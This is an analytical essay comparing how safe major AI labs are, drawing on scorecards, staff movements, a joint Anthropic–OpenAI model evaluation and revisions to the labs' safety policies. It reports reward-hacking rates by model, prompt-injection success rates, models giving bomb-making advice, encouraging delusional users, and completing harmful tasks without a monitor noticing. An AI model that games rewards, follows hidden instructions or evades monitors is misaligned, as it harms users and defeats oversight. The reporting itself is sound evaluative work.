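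In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple signed in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to show it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

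OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta and Amazon both scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%.

OpenAI scored 25 and Anthropic 24, a difference of one indicator. Two researchers first scored every company separately and disagreed on 117 of 480 judgments, or about seven per company. The whole team then settled those cases. With that much room for interpretation, a one-point lead is no reason to think OpenAI kept its promises better.

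Some points were also easy to earn. Every company reported what its models can do, which helps to market them. Many got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images because none of their models produce either. Meta earned the child-protection point by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies scored lowest on matters they tend to keep private. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues accept that a company could weaken its security by describing it in too much detail. Only Google and the start-up Inflection, not OpenAI or Anthropic, earned the point for showing that they gave enough resources or authority to their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product.

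### Who discloses the most?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness and is not presented as a measure of safety. Its 100 indicators cover a company's whole AI business, including where it gets training data, how much energy it uses and what effect its models have on the economy. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies.

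The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the scoring became stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says the team raised the standard for several indicators. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, published its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

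IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI, which was ahead on only two indicators, one about rewards for finding flaws in its AI and the other about how long it keeps data.

The effort a company puts into paperwork also affects these scores. The researchers asked companies to submit their own transparency reports, and those that did scored considerably higher. The researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Some of the gap between IBM and Anthropic may therefore reflect a difference in effort.

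### Where the rankings agree

The four exercises place the main labs as follows. The White House study and the Transparency Index grade Google as a whole.

| | AI Safety Index (out of 4.3) | SaferAI's framework grades | White House commitments | Transparency Index (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83% | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind or Google | 2.01 | 20% | 77% | Middle group |
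| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 67% | Middle group |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Did not sign | 14 |

Anthropic ranks first and OpenAI second in the first three columns, except in the White House study, where OpenAI is first. Google scored higher than OpenAI on transparency. Of these five labs, xAI comes last wherever it appears. Meta is usually behind Google, but it scored a point higher in SaferAI's grading because its framework is more specific.

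The percentages in different columns are not comparable. OpenAI got 83% in one study and 33% in another, largely because the standards differ. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard, while Stelling and colleagues compared company policies with the best practice of much older industries. Accurate news reports could therefore give readers opposite impressions of the company, depending on which figure they cite.

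Agreement between the four scorecards is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own reviewers gave the grades. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index. All four scorecards also rely heavily on documents that the labs wrote about themselves, so if those documents make a lab look better than it is, every scorecard could repeat the error.

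### Do scorecards reward openness rather than safety?

A careful but secretive lab would do badly on all of these scorecards. The Institute concedes much of this, saying that it has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice, cannot verify individual companies' claims, and must assume their official reports are truthful. It leaves out spending on the security of model weights because labs rarely disclose it. It also accepts that it may undervalue a lab's safety culture, which is hard to document.

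In reply, the Future of Life Institute says it chose indicators that show outsiders meaningful differences between companies, and used the survey to let companies fill gaps in the public record. Its staff searched for evidence on every company the same way and used investigative journalism to learn about undisclosed practices. They also gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, because Chinese labs answer to binding rules and have less reason to publish voluntary policies. These steps make the comparison fairer but do not remove the problem.

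Two of the indicators are only loosely connected to safety. Labs can gain credit for answering the Institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A very careful lab could still decline to do either.

These two indicators probably have only a small direct effect on a company's score. Both belong to the information sharing domain, which has ten indicators. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, moving one from an F to an A+ would raise the company's grade in that domain by 0.43 and its overall score by 0.07. Changing both by that much could not close the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

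Answering the survey can also help a company in other domains, because reviewers use the answers as evidence. They learned details of the whistleblowing policies at Meta and Google DeepMind from survey answers. The five companies that answered also have the five highest scores. But they include the labs that had published the most anyway, and one of them, Z.ai, finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer.

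Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends partly on the domains closest to openness. With the letter grades converted to numbers, the two labs tie on risk assessment (2.3) and existential safety (1.3). Anthropic leads on current harms (2.7 to 2.0), safety frameworks (2.7 to 2.3), governance (3.0 to 2.0) and information sharing (3.3 to 2.7). Across all six domains, Anthropic averages 2.55 and OpenAI 2.10.

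Without governance and information sharing, Anthropic averages 2.25 and OpenAI 1.98, which narrows Anthropic's lead from 0.45 across all six domains to just over 0.27. The six-domain averages are lower than the published scores of 2.66 and 2.28 because letter grades omit fractions. If the omitted fractions were as unfavourable to Anthropic as possible, the two labs would be almost exactly level on the four remaining domains.

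The calculation is only a rough test. It leaves out governance, which covers more than openness, since a whistleblowing policy can protect employees who report a danger. The four remaining domains also depend partly on disclosure. One risk assessment indicator, for instance, is how openly a lab describes its methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. But the result still counts against the idea that Anthropic leads OpenAI only because it publishes more.

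Openness alone does not earn a good safety grade either. DeepSeek is in the same middle group as Anthropic on the Transparency Index, yet it failed the AI Safety Index, which gives most weight to disclosures about safety. Disclosure can also expose a lab to criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose the timing of outside testing relative to its own use of a model. It revealed that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the Institute now recommends that it assess the risks of internal use before its staff start using a model widely.

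### Testing the models directly

Raters can avoid much of this problem by testing how models behave. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, two of Anthropic's Claude models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

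Google did best on another benchmark, which measures how easily an attacker can take control of a model by hiding instructions in material it reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against a model from the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's.

OpenAI leads one test and Google the other, while Anthropic does well on both. These results are some evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI rank high on the Index not only because they publish more. They don't support a fixed order among the top three, and Google's results show that a lab's score can depend heavily on which model a rater tests.

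Gray Swan has connections to the industry. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also heads OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and the company developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, and Nvidia's poor result suggests that the partnership did not lead to lenient treatment. iAfrica also reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Tests like these can expose weaknesses that a lab's own documents omit, but they cannot show who inside the lab could stop a release because of them.

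## How do people who work in AI judge the labs?

People who build AI models see things that the public and outside graders miss, so their opinions of the labs should be useful. But nobody seems to have published a survey that asks AI researchers or safety specialists to compare today's labs by name on safety. The available evidence of their views is indirect and comes from surveys on related topics, job moves and insiders' comments about one another's companies.

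### What the surveys cover

In the most relevant survey, conducted before ChatGPT's release, 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences said how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little in Chinese ones or in Facebook, now Meta. The question concerned motives more than safety practices, and the answers are too old to reflect how the labs have behaved since.

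Other surveys cover dangers and remedies. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* reports how 51 experts, out of 92 contacted at AI labs, universities and civil society groups, responded to 50 statements about what labs should do. The responses show what those experts want from every lab, but not which lab they think comes closest. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That survey also covered timing and priorities, but did not compare labs. Its respondents came from a community that already takes these dangers very seriously, so they do not represent AI researchers in general.

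By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed a statement by lab employees on the pace of AI development, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. This may mean that concern is more common at Anthropic, but the counts are not ratings of the labs, since an employee could have signed out of worry about a rival, their own employer or the whole industry. Signing was also fairly safe, because Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had signed too.

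### What job moves show

Many AI researchers who could work elsewhere have chosen Anthropic. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. It also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely in the case of DeepMind.

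SignalFire invests in AI companies and uses the same data to help them recruit, so its report also advertises its services. Anthropic is not among the notable investments it lists. The age of the data is a bigger limitation. The 80% covers people who joined Anthropic between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic was then small and new, and its early recruits may have been unusually committed to it. The next edition, SignalFire (2026), gave no retention rates for individual labs, but it found that the labs are increasingly staffed like big technology companies.

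Other researchers measure how many people a company hires for each one it loses. OODA Loop reports SignalFire's figures for engineers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
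|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% (whole company) |
| Engineers hired for each one lost (OODA Loop) | 2.68 | 2.18 | 1.17 (Google) | 2.07 |
| Researchers and advanced engineers hired for each one lost, 2025 (Nolan) | 22 | 5.7 | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 |

Anthropic leads on every measure, but its lead over OpenAI ranges from slight to very large. The data come from two companies that counted different jobs, which may explain part of this variation.

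These ratios also depend heavily on growth. According to Zeki, the number of people in these roles has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. If each lab started the year with 100 of these people and lost 10, Anthropic would have to hire 162 to grow at that rate, OpenAI 107 and DeepMind 37. Their ratios of hires to departures would be about 16, 11 and 4, even though staff were equally likely to leave all three.

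Growth probably does not explain the whole gap. Working backwards from the actual ratios gives an estimated annual loss of about 7% of researchers and engineers at Anthropic and about 21% at OpenAI. This estimate is rough, because it combines average growth over several years with ratios for 2025, but it suggests that people were leaving OpenAI at a higher rate.

Growth also affects moves between labs, because a fast-growing lab has more vacancies for its rivals' staff to fill. SignalFire expected some staff to move to Anthropic because it was the "hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team to recruit from.

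### Why people move

People in AI mostly give reasons other than safety for changing jobs. Some want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies list on the stock market, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Researchers also care about access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to pursue their own technical ideas. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers, shares in rival companies, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. DeepMind had also made it harder for researchers to publish their work.

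SignalFire credits Anthropic's success to the autonomy it gives staff, its flexible work and the popularity of Claude among developers. It does not mention safety. Some employees may also stay at a lab because leaving is hard. Fortune (2025) reported that companies were trying to keep researchers with very high pay and strict non-compete agreements, which restrict work for a rival.

Where people go when they leave a lab also suggests that safety is not their main motive. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. More went to Meta than to OpenAI, even though Meta ranks lower on the AI Safety Index.

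Job moves are good evidence that Anthropic is an attractive employer but weak evidence that people in the industry think it is safer. Some people surely choose Anthropic for its mission. TechRepublic notes that Amodei was unwilling to match Meta's salary offers, so employees who turned Meta down must have valued something else at Anthropic. That may have been the mission for some and the quickly rising value of Anthropic's shares for others. A source told Axios that Amodei himself has worried about new recruits coming for the money.

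### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models for safety in June and early July 2025, each using its own tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results. OpenAI published its own findings the same day.

Anthropic's researchers compared four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the largest test, a version of Claude invented difficult situations, played the user and tried to draw the model being tested into bad behaviour over dozens of exchanges. Claude also scored the conversations, usually with the tested model's identity hidden.

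OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's best models on most of these measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially when a simulated user wanted help to cause harm. They often gave detailed advice on subjects such as making bombs or planning a terrorist attack when simply asked. Claude Opus 4 sometimes helped too, but it usually took more persuading and gave less help. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to encourage users who seemed delusional.

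These results do not put one company clearly ahead of the other. The most cautious OpenAI model matched or beat Anthropic's, while two other OpenAI models were much more willing to help with misuse. Bowman and colleagues also give inconsistent accounts of o4-mini. In their summary, they say it was at least as well behaved as Anthropic's models, but in their detailed findings they list it among the models that were worse in many respects.

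The results also depended on the test. When a different automated auditor made many short attempts to get harmful answers, o3 no longer did better than the Claude models. In a test of whether models could carry out a harmful task without a monitor noticing, Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's models did. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to Claude being more capable under the test conditions, which did not let models keep their private reasoning from one step to the next.

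Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with them in about 6% of conversations in the main test. But Anthropic had also designed some scenarios around Claude's known faults, which could have made Claude look worse. Because of such problems, Bowman and colleagues looked for broad patterns of behaviour rather than trying to measure the gap between the companies precisely.

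The exercise also tested only the models, not the products or the companies behind them. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models for the tests, so the results do not show what a customer of ChatGPT or Claude would have encountered. Newer models have since replaced all six.

Still, Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its rival look bad, so its published finding that o3 was as good as its own models or better is more credible than a finding in its own favour would have been. Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of their testing, because they take a lot of organising and each company's staff know the other's models less well.

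### The case against Anthropic

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics share its worries about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's founders argued that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, so a company that cares about safety has to build them. The critics say that Anthropic has sped up the race it warns about, and that its governance would not make it slow down if that became necessary.

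The argument about speed goes back to OpenAI, where several of Anthropic's founders worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which showed how much models gained from larger-scale training. At Anthropic they were more cautious at first. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for research before selling it. Some early investors got the impression that Anthropic would not release models more advanced than its competitors'. But in March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals on most common tests.

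Some Anthropic employees have said that holding back was a strategy at the time and never a formal commitment. If they are right, Anthropic did not break a promise. The critics could still be right that Anthropic is speeding up the race, because a stronger Claude gives OpenAI and Google a reason to move faster, whatever Anthropic told its investors.

The critics also object to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors and is meant to protect its mission. The agreement setting out investors' rights is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether those directors can dismiss the chief executive. Investors may also have influence that no agreement mentions, because a company that needs billions of dollars for its next model has reason to keep them happy.

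Critics also point to changes in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. An early version committed the company to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Anthropic later dropped that commitment, and critics say its change log did not mention the removal. In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that would apply to the model. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. In February 2026, Anthropic retreated from the pause commitment itself.

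Anthropic may have made these changes because it had learned which commitments were workable. Critics reply that if it were only learning, some changes should have made the policy stricter, and they think nearly all have loosened it. They overstate the case, because Anthropic has also taken on new duties, such as publishing regular Risk Reports. But having to publish a report restricts a company much less than having to stop training.

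The critics see the same pattern in Anthropic's lobbying. In 2024 it opposed parts of a California bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state sue a careless lab before a disaster happened. Anthropic argued that the field was too young for legislators to write its safety standards into law. The critics took this to mean that Anthropic wanted the public to rely on voluntary promises it could later change.

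### Can a careful lab raise standards elsewhere?

Anthropic's defenders say that its rivals would have built powerful models anyway, and that if the most safety-conscious researchers had stayed out, the companies at the frontier would have been less careful. They also argue that by competing successfully, Anthropic can show that precautions need not ruin a business, which makes it harder for other labs to refuse to take them. Amodei has described this as pulling the industry towards a position where every company can be "the good guy".

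Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic published its safety framework first, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar ones. Anthropic has also released some of its testing materials for other developers to use. But governments were also pressing companies to adopt safety frameworks, notably at the Seoul summit, so Anthropic was not the only influence.

Labs can also follow one another in lowering their standards. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some have made a pause depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers argue that this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". This is a serious problem for Anthropic's defenders, because a pause commitment matters most when a company is under pressure to keep up with its rivals, and these labs loosened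 theirs as competition intensified.

Frameworks and pledges cannot settle the argument, because both sides can explain why a company would publish and later revise them. Decisions that cost a lab money would be more informative. The defenders' case would be much stronger if another lab had copied a precaution from Anthropic without being legally required to, and had kept to it even when it delayed a profitable product. Internal plans showing that OpenAI or Google had moved up a release in response to Claude would support the critics.

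Anthropic could answer part of the criticism of its governance now by publishing the agreement with its investors. An example of the Trust or the board stopping a release that executives wanted would be stronger evidence.

A better survey would anonymously question people who have worked at more than one lab and no longer hold shares in any of them. It would ask how often managers at each lab had delayed or changed a release after safety staff objected, and what happened to those who objected. Asking which lab is "safer" would mostly collect general impressions.

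## Do published safety policies make a lab more credible?

A safety framework makes a lab more credible only if a careless lab would not have published the same thing. Any company can call safety its priority without giving anything up. A commitment to pause development could seriously hurt a lab, because the lab may one day have to choose between breaking its word and losing months to its rivals.

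A promise in a published safety policy is a costly signal, meaning a statement or action that persuades because the sender would lose something if it were insincere or withdrawn. If the lab would lose too little, the promise persuades nobody who thinks it through.

### A pause commitment in numbers

Suppose a careful lab and a careless lab are each deciding whether to make a pause commitment. The numbers are invented. Either lab gains 10 in reputation by making the commitment, in the form of customers, recruits and goodwill from governments. The careful lab loses 6 by keeping it, because it would have built most of the safeguards anyway and expects few pauses. The careless lab loses 15, because it would have to stop often or pay for precautions it does not want.

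The careful lab comes out 4 ahead by promising, but the careless lab would end up 5 behind, so only the careful lab makes the promise. Outsiders can therefore tell the two apart.

Now suppose either lab can rewrite the promise later, losing 2 to bad publicity. The careless lab can make the promise, collect the 10, rewrite it before it has to pause, and come out 8 ahead. Both labs therefore make the promise, so outsiders can't use it to tell them apart. Even the careful lab would gain more by rewriting the promise (8) than by keeping it (4).

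A higher price for rewriting changes the result again. The table assumes that each lab does whatever pays best.

| Cost of rewriting | Careful lab | Careless lab | What tells outsiders the labs apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Promises, then rewrites | Promises, then rewrites | Nothing |
| 8 | Promises and keeps its word | Promises, then rewrites | Whether a lab keeps the promise |
| 12 | Promises and keeps its word | Makes no promise | Whether a lab makes the promise |

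If rewriting a policy costs 8, outsiders learn a lot once keeping the promise becomes inconvenient, but nothing when the labs publish their policies.

Real labs are harder to judge, because how much a lab would lose by pausing depends on its market position as well as its care. A company far behind the leaders can promise to stop at a dangerous threshold it never expects to reach. Promises about the distant future are also easy to make. When Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, language models were, by Anthropic's description, essentially chat interfaces, and the models that might have forced a long pause did not yet exist.

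### Four kinds of costly signal

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They wrote mainly for governments, which need to judge one another's intentions about military AI, but one of their three case studies covers companies. They distinguish four kinds of signal by when the sender bears the burden.

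| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it goes back on a public commitment | A promise to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, after sending the signal | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though it may recover some of the cost | Investment in AI models that are easier to interpret |

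A safety framework is mostly a public promise that limits what a lab can do later. It works only if somebody remembers the promise and penalizes the lab for breaking it. By contrast, a lab cannot recover money spent on testing facilities by editing a document. But outsiders can read a framework much more easily than they can inspect a lab's budget. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also cautions that companies may think about these penalties and expenses differently from governments, and that not every signal is intentional.

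The case study on companies compared two attempts to show restraint. In March 2023, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 that described dangers it had found in the model and its efforts to reduce them. Imbrie and colleagues counted this as a real signal of concern for safety, but thought OpenAI had overshadowed it by launching ChatGPT four months earlier, which pushed other companies to rush out their own products.

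Anthropic held Claude back until another company released a similarly capable system. The brief classed this as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up possible revenue for as long as it waited. That made the delay more persuasive than a statement about the dangers of racing, but the delay did not bind Anthropic later, as the marketing of Claude 3 Opus showed.

### The quarrel on OpenAI's board

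Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board when the brief came out in October 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded her for it, according to Futurism's account of a New York Times report. He wrote in an email that the brief put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker report, based on a source familiar with the events, that Altman then tried to force Toner out by setting board members against each other.

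In November the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days after a revolt by employees. Toner lost her seat. Axios (2023) described the paper as one source of tension between Altman and the board. Toner gave a much broader reason for the dismissal in an interview examined in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. The paper probably made a bad relationship worse but is unlikely to have caused the dismissal by itself.

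The quarrel shows that Altman, a lab's chief executive, thought a comparison with a rival could do real harm. His worry was reasonable, since an investigator could quote a director's criticism against her own company. Toner's position as a director also gave her criticism weight, because she put that position at risk by praising a competitor. An Anthropic employee who wrote the same thing would not have taken that risk.

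### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In its first policy, Anthropic wrote that the rules implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as PC Gamer reported. The May 2025 version was more specific. It set out tiers of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, and most of its detail concerned the third, ASL-3. If a model needed ASL-3 security that was not ready, Anthropic promised to pause training any model at least as capable. It also promised to withdraw a released model, or delete its weights, if temporary measures could not contain the danger.

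Even then, the promise had exceptions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures they judged equally protective, and Anthropic expected that it would rarely need stronger measures. A footnote also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced much of this.

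| | May 2025 (version 2.2) | February 2026 (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Pause training or withdraw the model, unless temporary measures are enough | Delay promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Required before AI could dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
| First threshold for automated AI research | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A model can fit two years of AI progress into one |
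| What Anthropic must show at that threshold | How it has reduced the risk from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level | Progress on listed safety projects, and a Risk Report checked by an outside reviewer |
| Regular reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when it releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months and a published list of safety goals |

In the first of the two situations, Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, and it would delay until its own were at least as good. Anthropic has not promised to delay if one serious competitor is reckless and close behind. It now writes of its most ambitious safeguards that "we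 cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes the change to Anthropic's policy as a lower starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were lax. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will add to them if competitors also add to theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower the protections it already had.

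### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that one company's pause may not make the world safer. It says that if a careful lab stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful lab can no longer do research on the best models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In a statement to Business Insider, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

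Anthropic also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

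Some of the strictest safeguards may also be beyond any company acting alone, so a lab that promises not to proceed without them may in effect be promising to stop. Anthropic cites a report in which the research institute RAND judged the highest of RAND's security levels "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

The old policy could also reward the wrong behaviour. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to add expensive safeguards or pause, so it had a reason to conclude that the model had not. GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund accept much of this case. They think Anthropic was better off admitting its limits than leaving in place a promise it would not have followed, or using the footnote to escape it. They also admit that they had never thought a pause likely, so they already doubted the promise.

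Still, the argument is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a binding commitment. According to Semafor, one of Anthropic's board members wrote that the new system was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up before they reached the Sirens because he knew he would want to steer towards them. Competitive pressure was foreseeable in 2023, and resisting it was much of the purpose of a pause commitment.

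### Did Anthropic move the goalposts?

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the labs' retreat from their pause commitments "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. This criticism is strongest when a lab relaxes a rule just before its models would trigger it.

One of Anthropic's changes comes close. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals. On 10 February 2026, the company concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that threshold. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would have liked. Anthropic dropped the threshold in its new policy two weeks later.

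That timing does not prove bad faith. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same issues, and the new policy requires regular reports on that danger. A threshold that nobody can measure is also a poor rule. But an outsider who sees only the documents cannot tell whether a company fixed an unworkable rule or removed an inconvenient one. Anthropic could have reduced the suspicion by applying the old requirement to its current models and the new rules only to later ones.

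Anthropic has also changed the replacement threshold twice. In April, it clarified that a model would have to double the pace of AI progress as a whole, so doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July, it decided that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The company says the idea has been hard to put into practice. The threshold matters because a model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", and both of Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to highly capable models.

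Other revisions have added checks. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations that its formal promises do not cover. This restores some of the old language, but it is a weak commitment because almost any company could promise to consider pausing.

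### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. The second version, from April 2025, keeps only the high and critical thresholds.

The new version also covers less. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the catastrophic risks it tracks, and said it would use other policies to address the danger that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale. It also dropped a promise to safety-test versions of its models specially trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Without such tests, a lab could underestimate what a determined expert might get a model to do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher,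 told his followers that he was glad overall to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Obsolete.

OpenAI presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most severe dangers, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous". Narrowing a framework can be defended, since a lab that tracks too many dangers may test for all of them poorly. That argument supports removing persuasion, which OpenAI moved to other policies, more than it supports dropping tests for dangers that OpenAI still tracked.

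Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its promises depend on what other companies do. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the danger has changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's October 2024 footnote contained a similar clause, and GovAI notes that an earlier version applied only in an "extreme emergency".

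If these clauses let each lab relax its rules when another does, one reckless company can free all the others to do the same. Labs also know little about one another's safeguards, so a lab under commercial pressure could in good faith overestimate how careless its rivals are.

### Did the revisions cost either lab its standing?

Anthropic lost some credibility among specialists. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund also report a loss of trust, and write that Anthropic had let people believe the pause commitment was binding and failed to correct them.

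The Future of Life Institute's panel still ranked Anthropic first overall, and its published grades do not show how many marks Anthropic lost because of the rewrite. SaferAI's grades predate the rewrite, so grading again with the same criteria would be a useful test.

The public seems to have hardly noticed the new policy. Anthropic published it two days before refusing the Pentagon's terms, and the refusal became the bigger story. Claude then rose to first place among free apps in Apple's US store, according to a Guardian report cited by Kim. The policy change may have limited the small rise in net trust that Morning Consult found, but the poll was taken after both events, so it cannot separate their effects.

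The effect of OpenAI's revision to its Preparedness Framework is even harder to assess. Net trust in the company fell slightly over the following year, but few people had heard of the framework, and lawsuits, the company's own Pentagon contract and general unease about AI could all have contributed to the fall.

In the terms of the worked example, a lab that rewrites its safety policy seems to lose closer to 2 than to 12 at first. It may lose more later if fewer people believe its next promise. That would matter most to Anthropic, which has gained more than its rivals from being thought careful and now asks outsiders to trust goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

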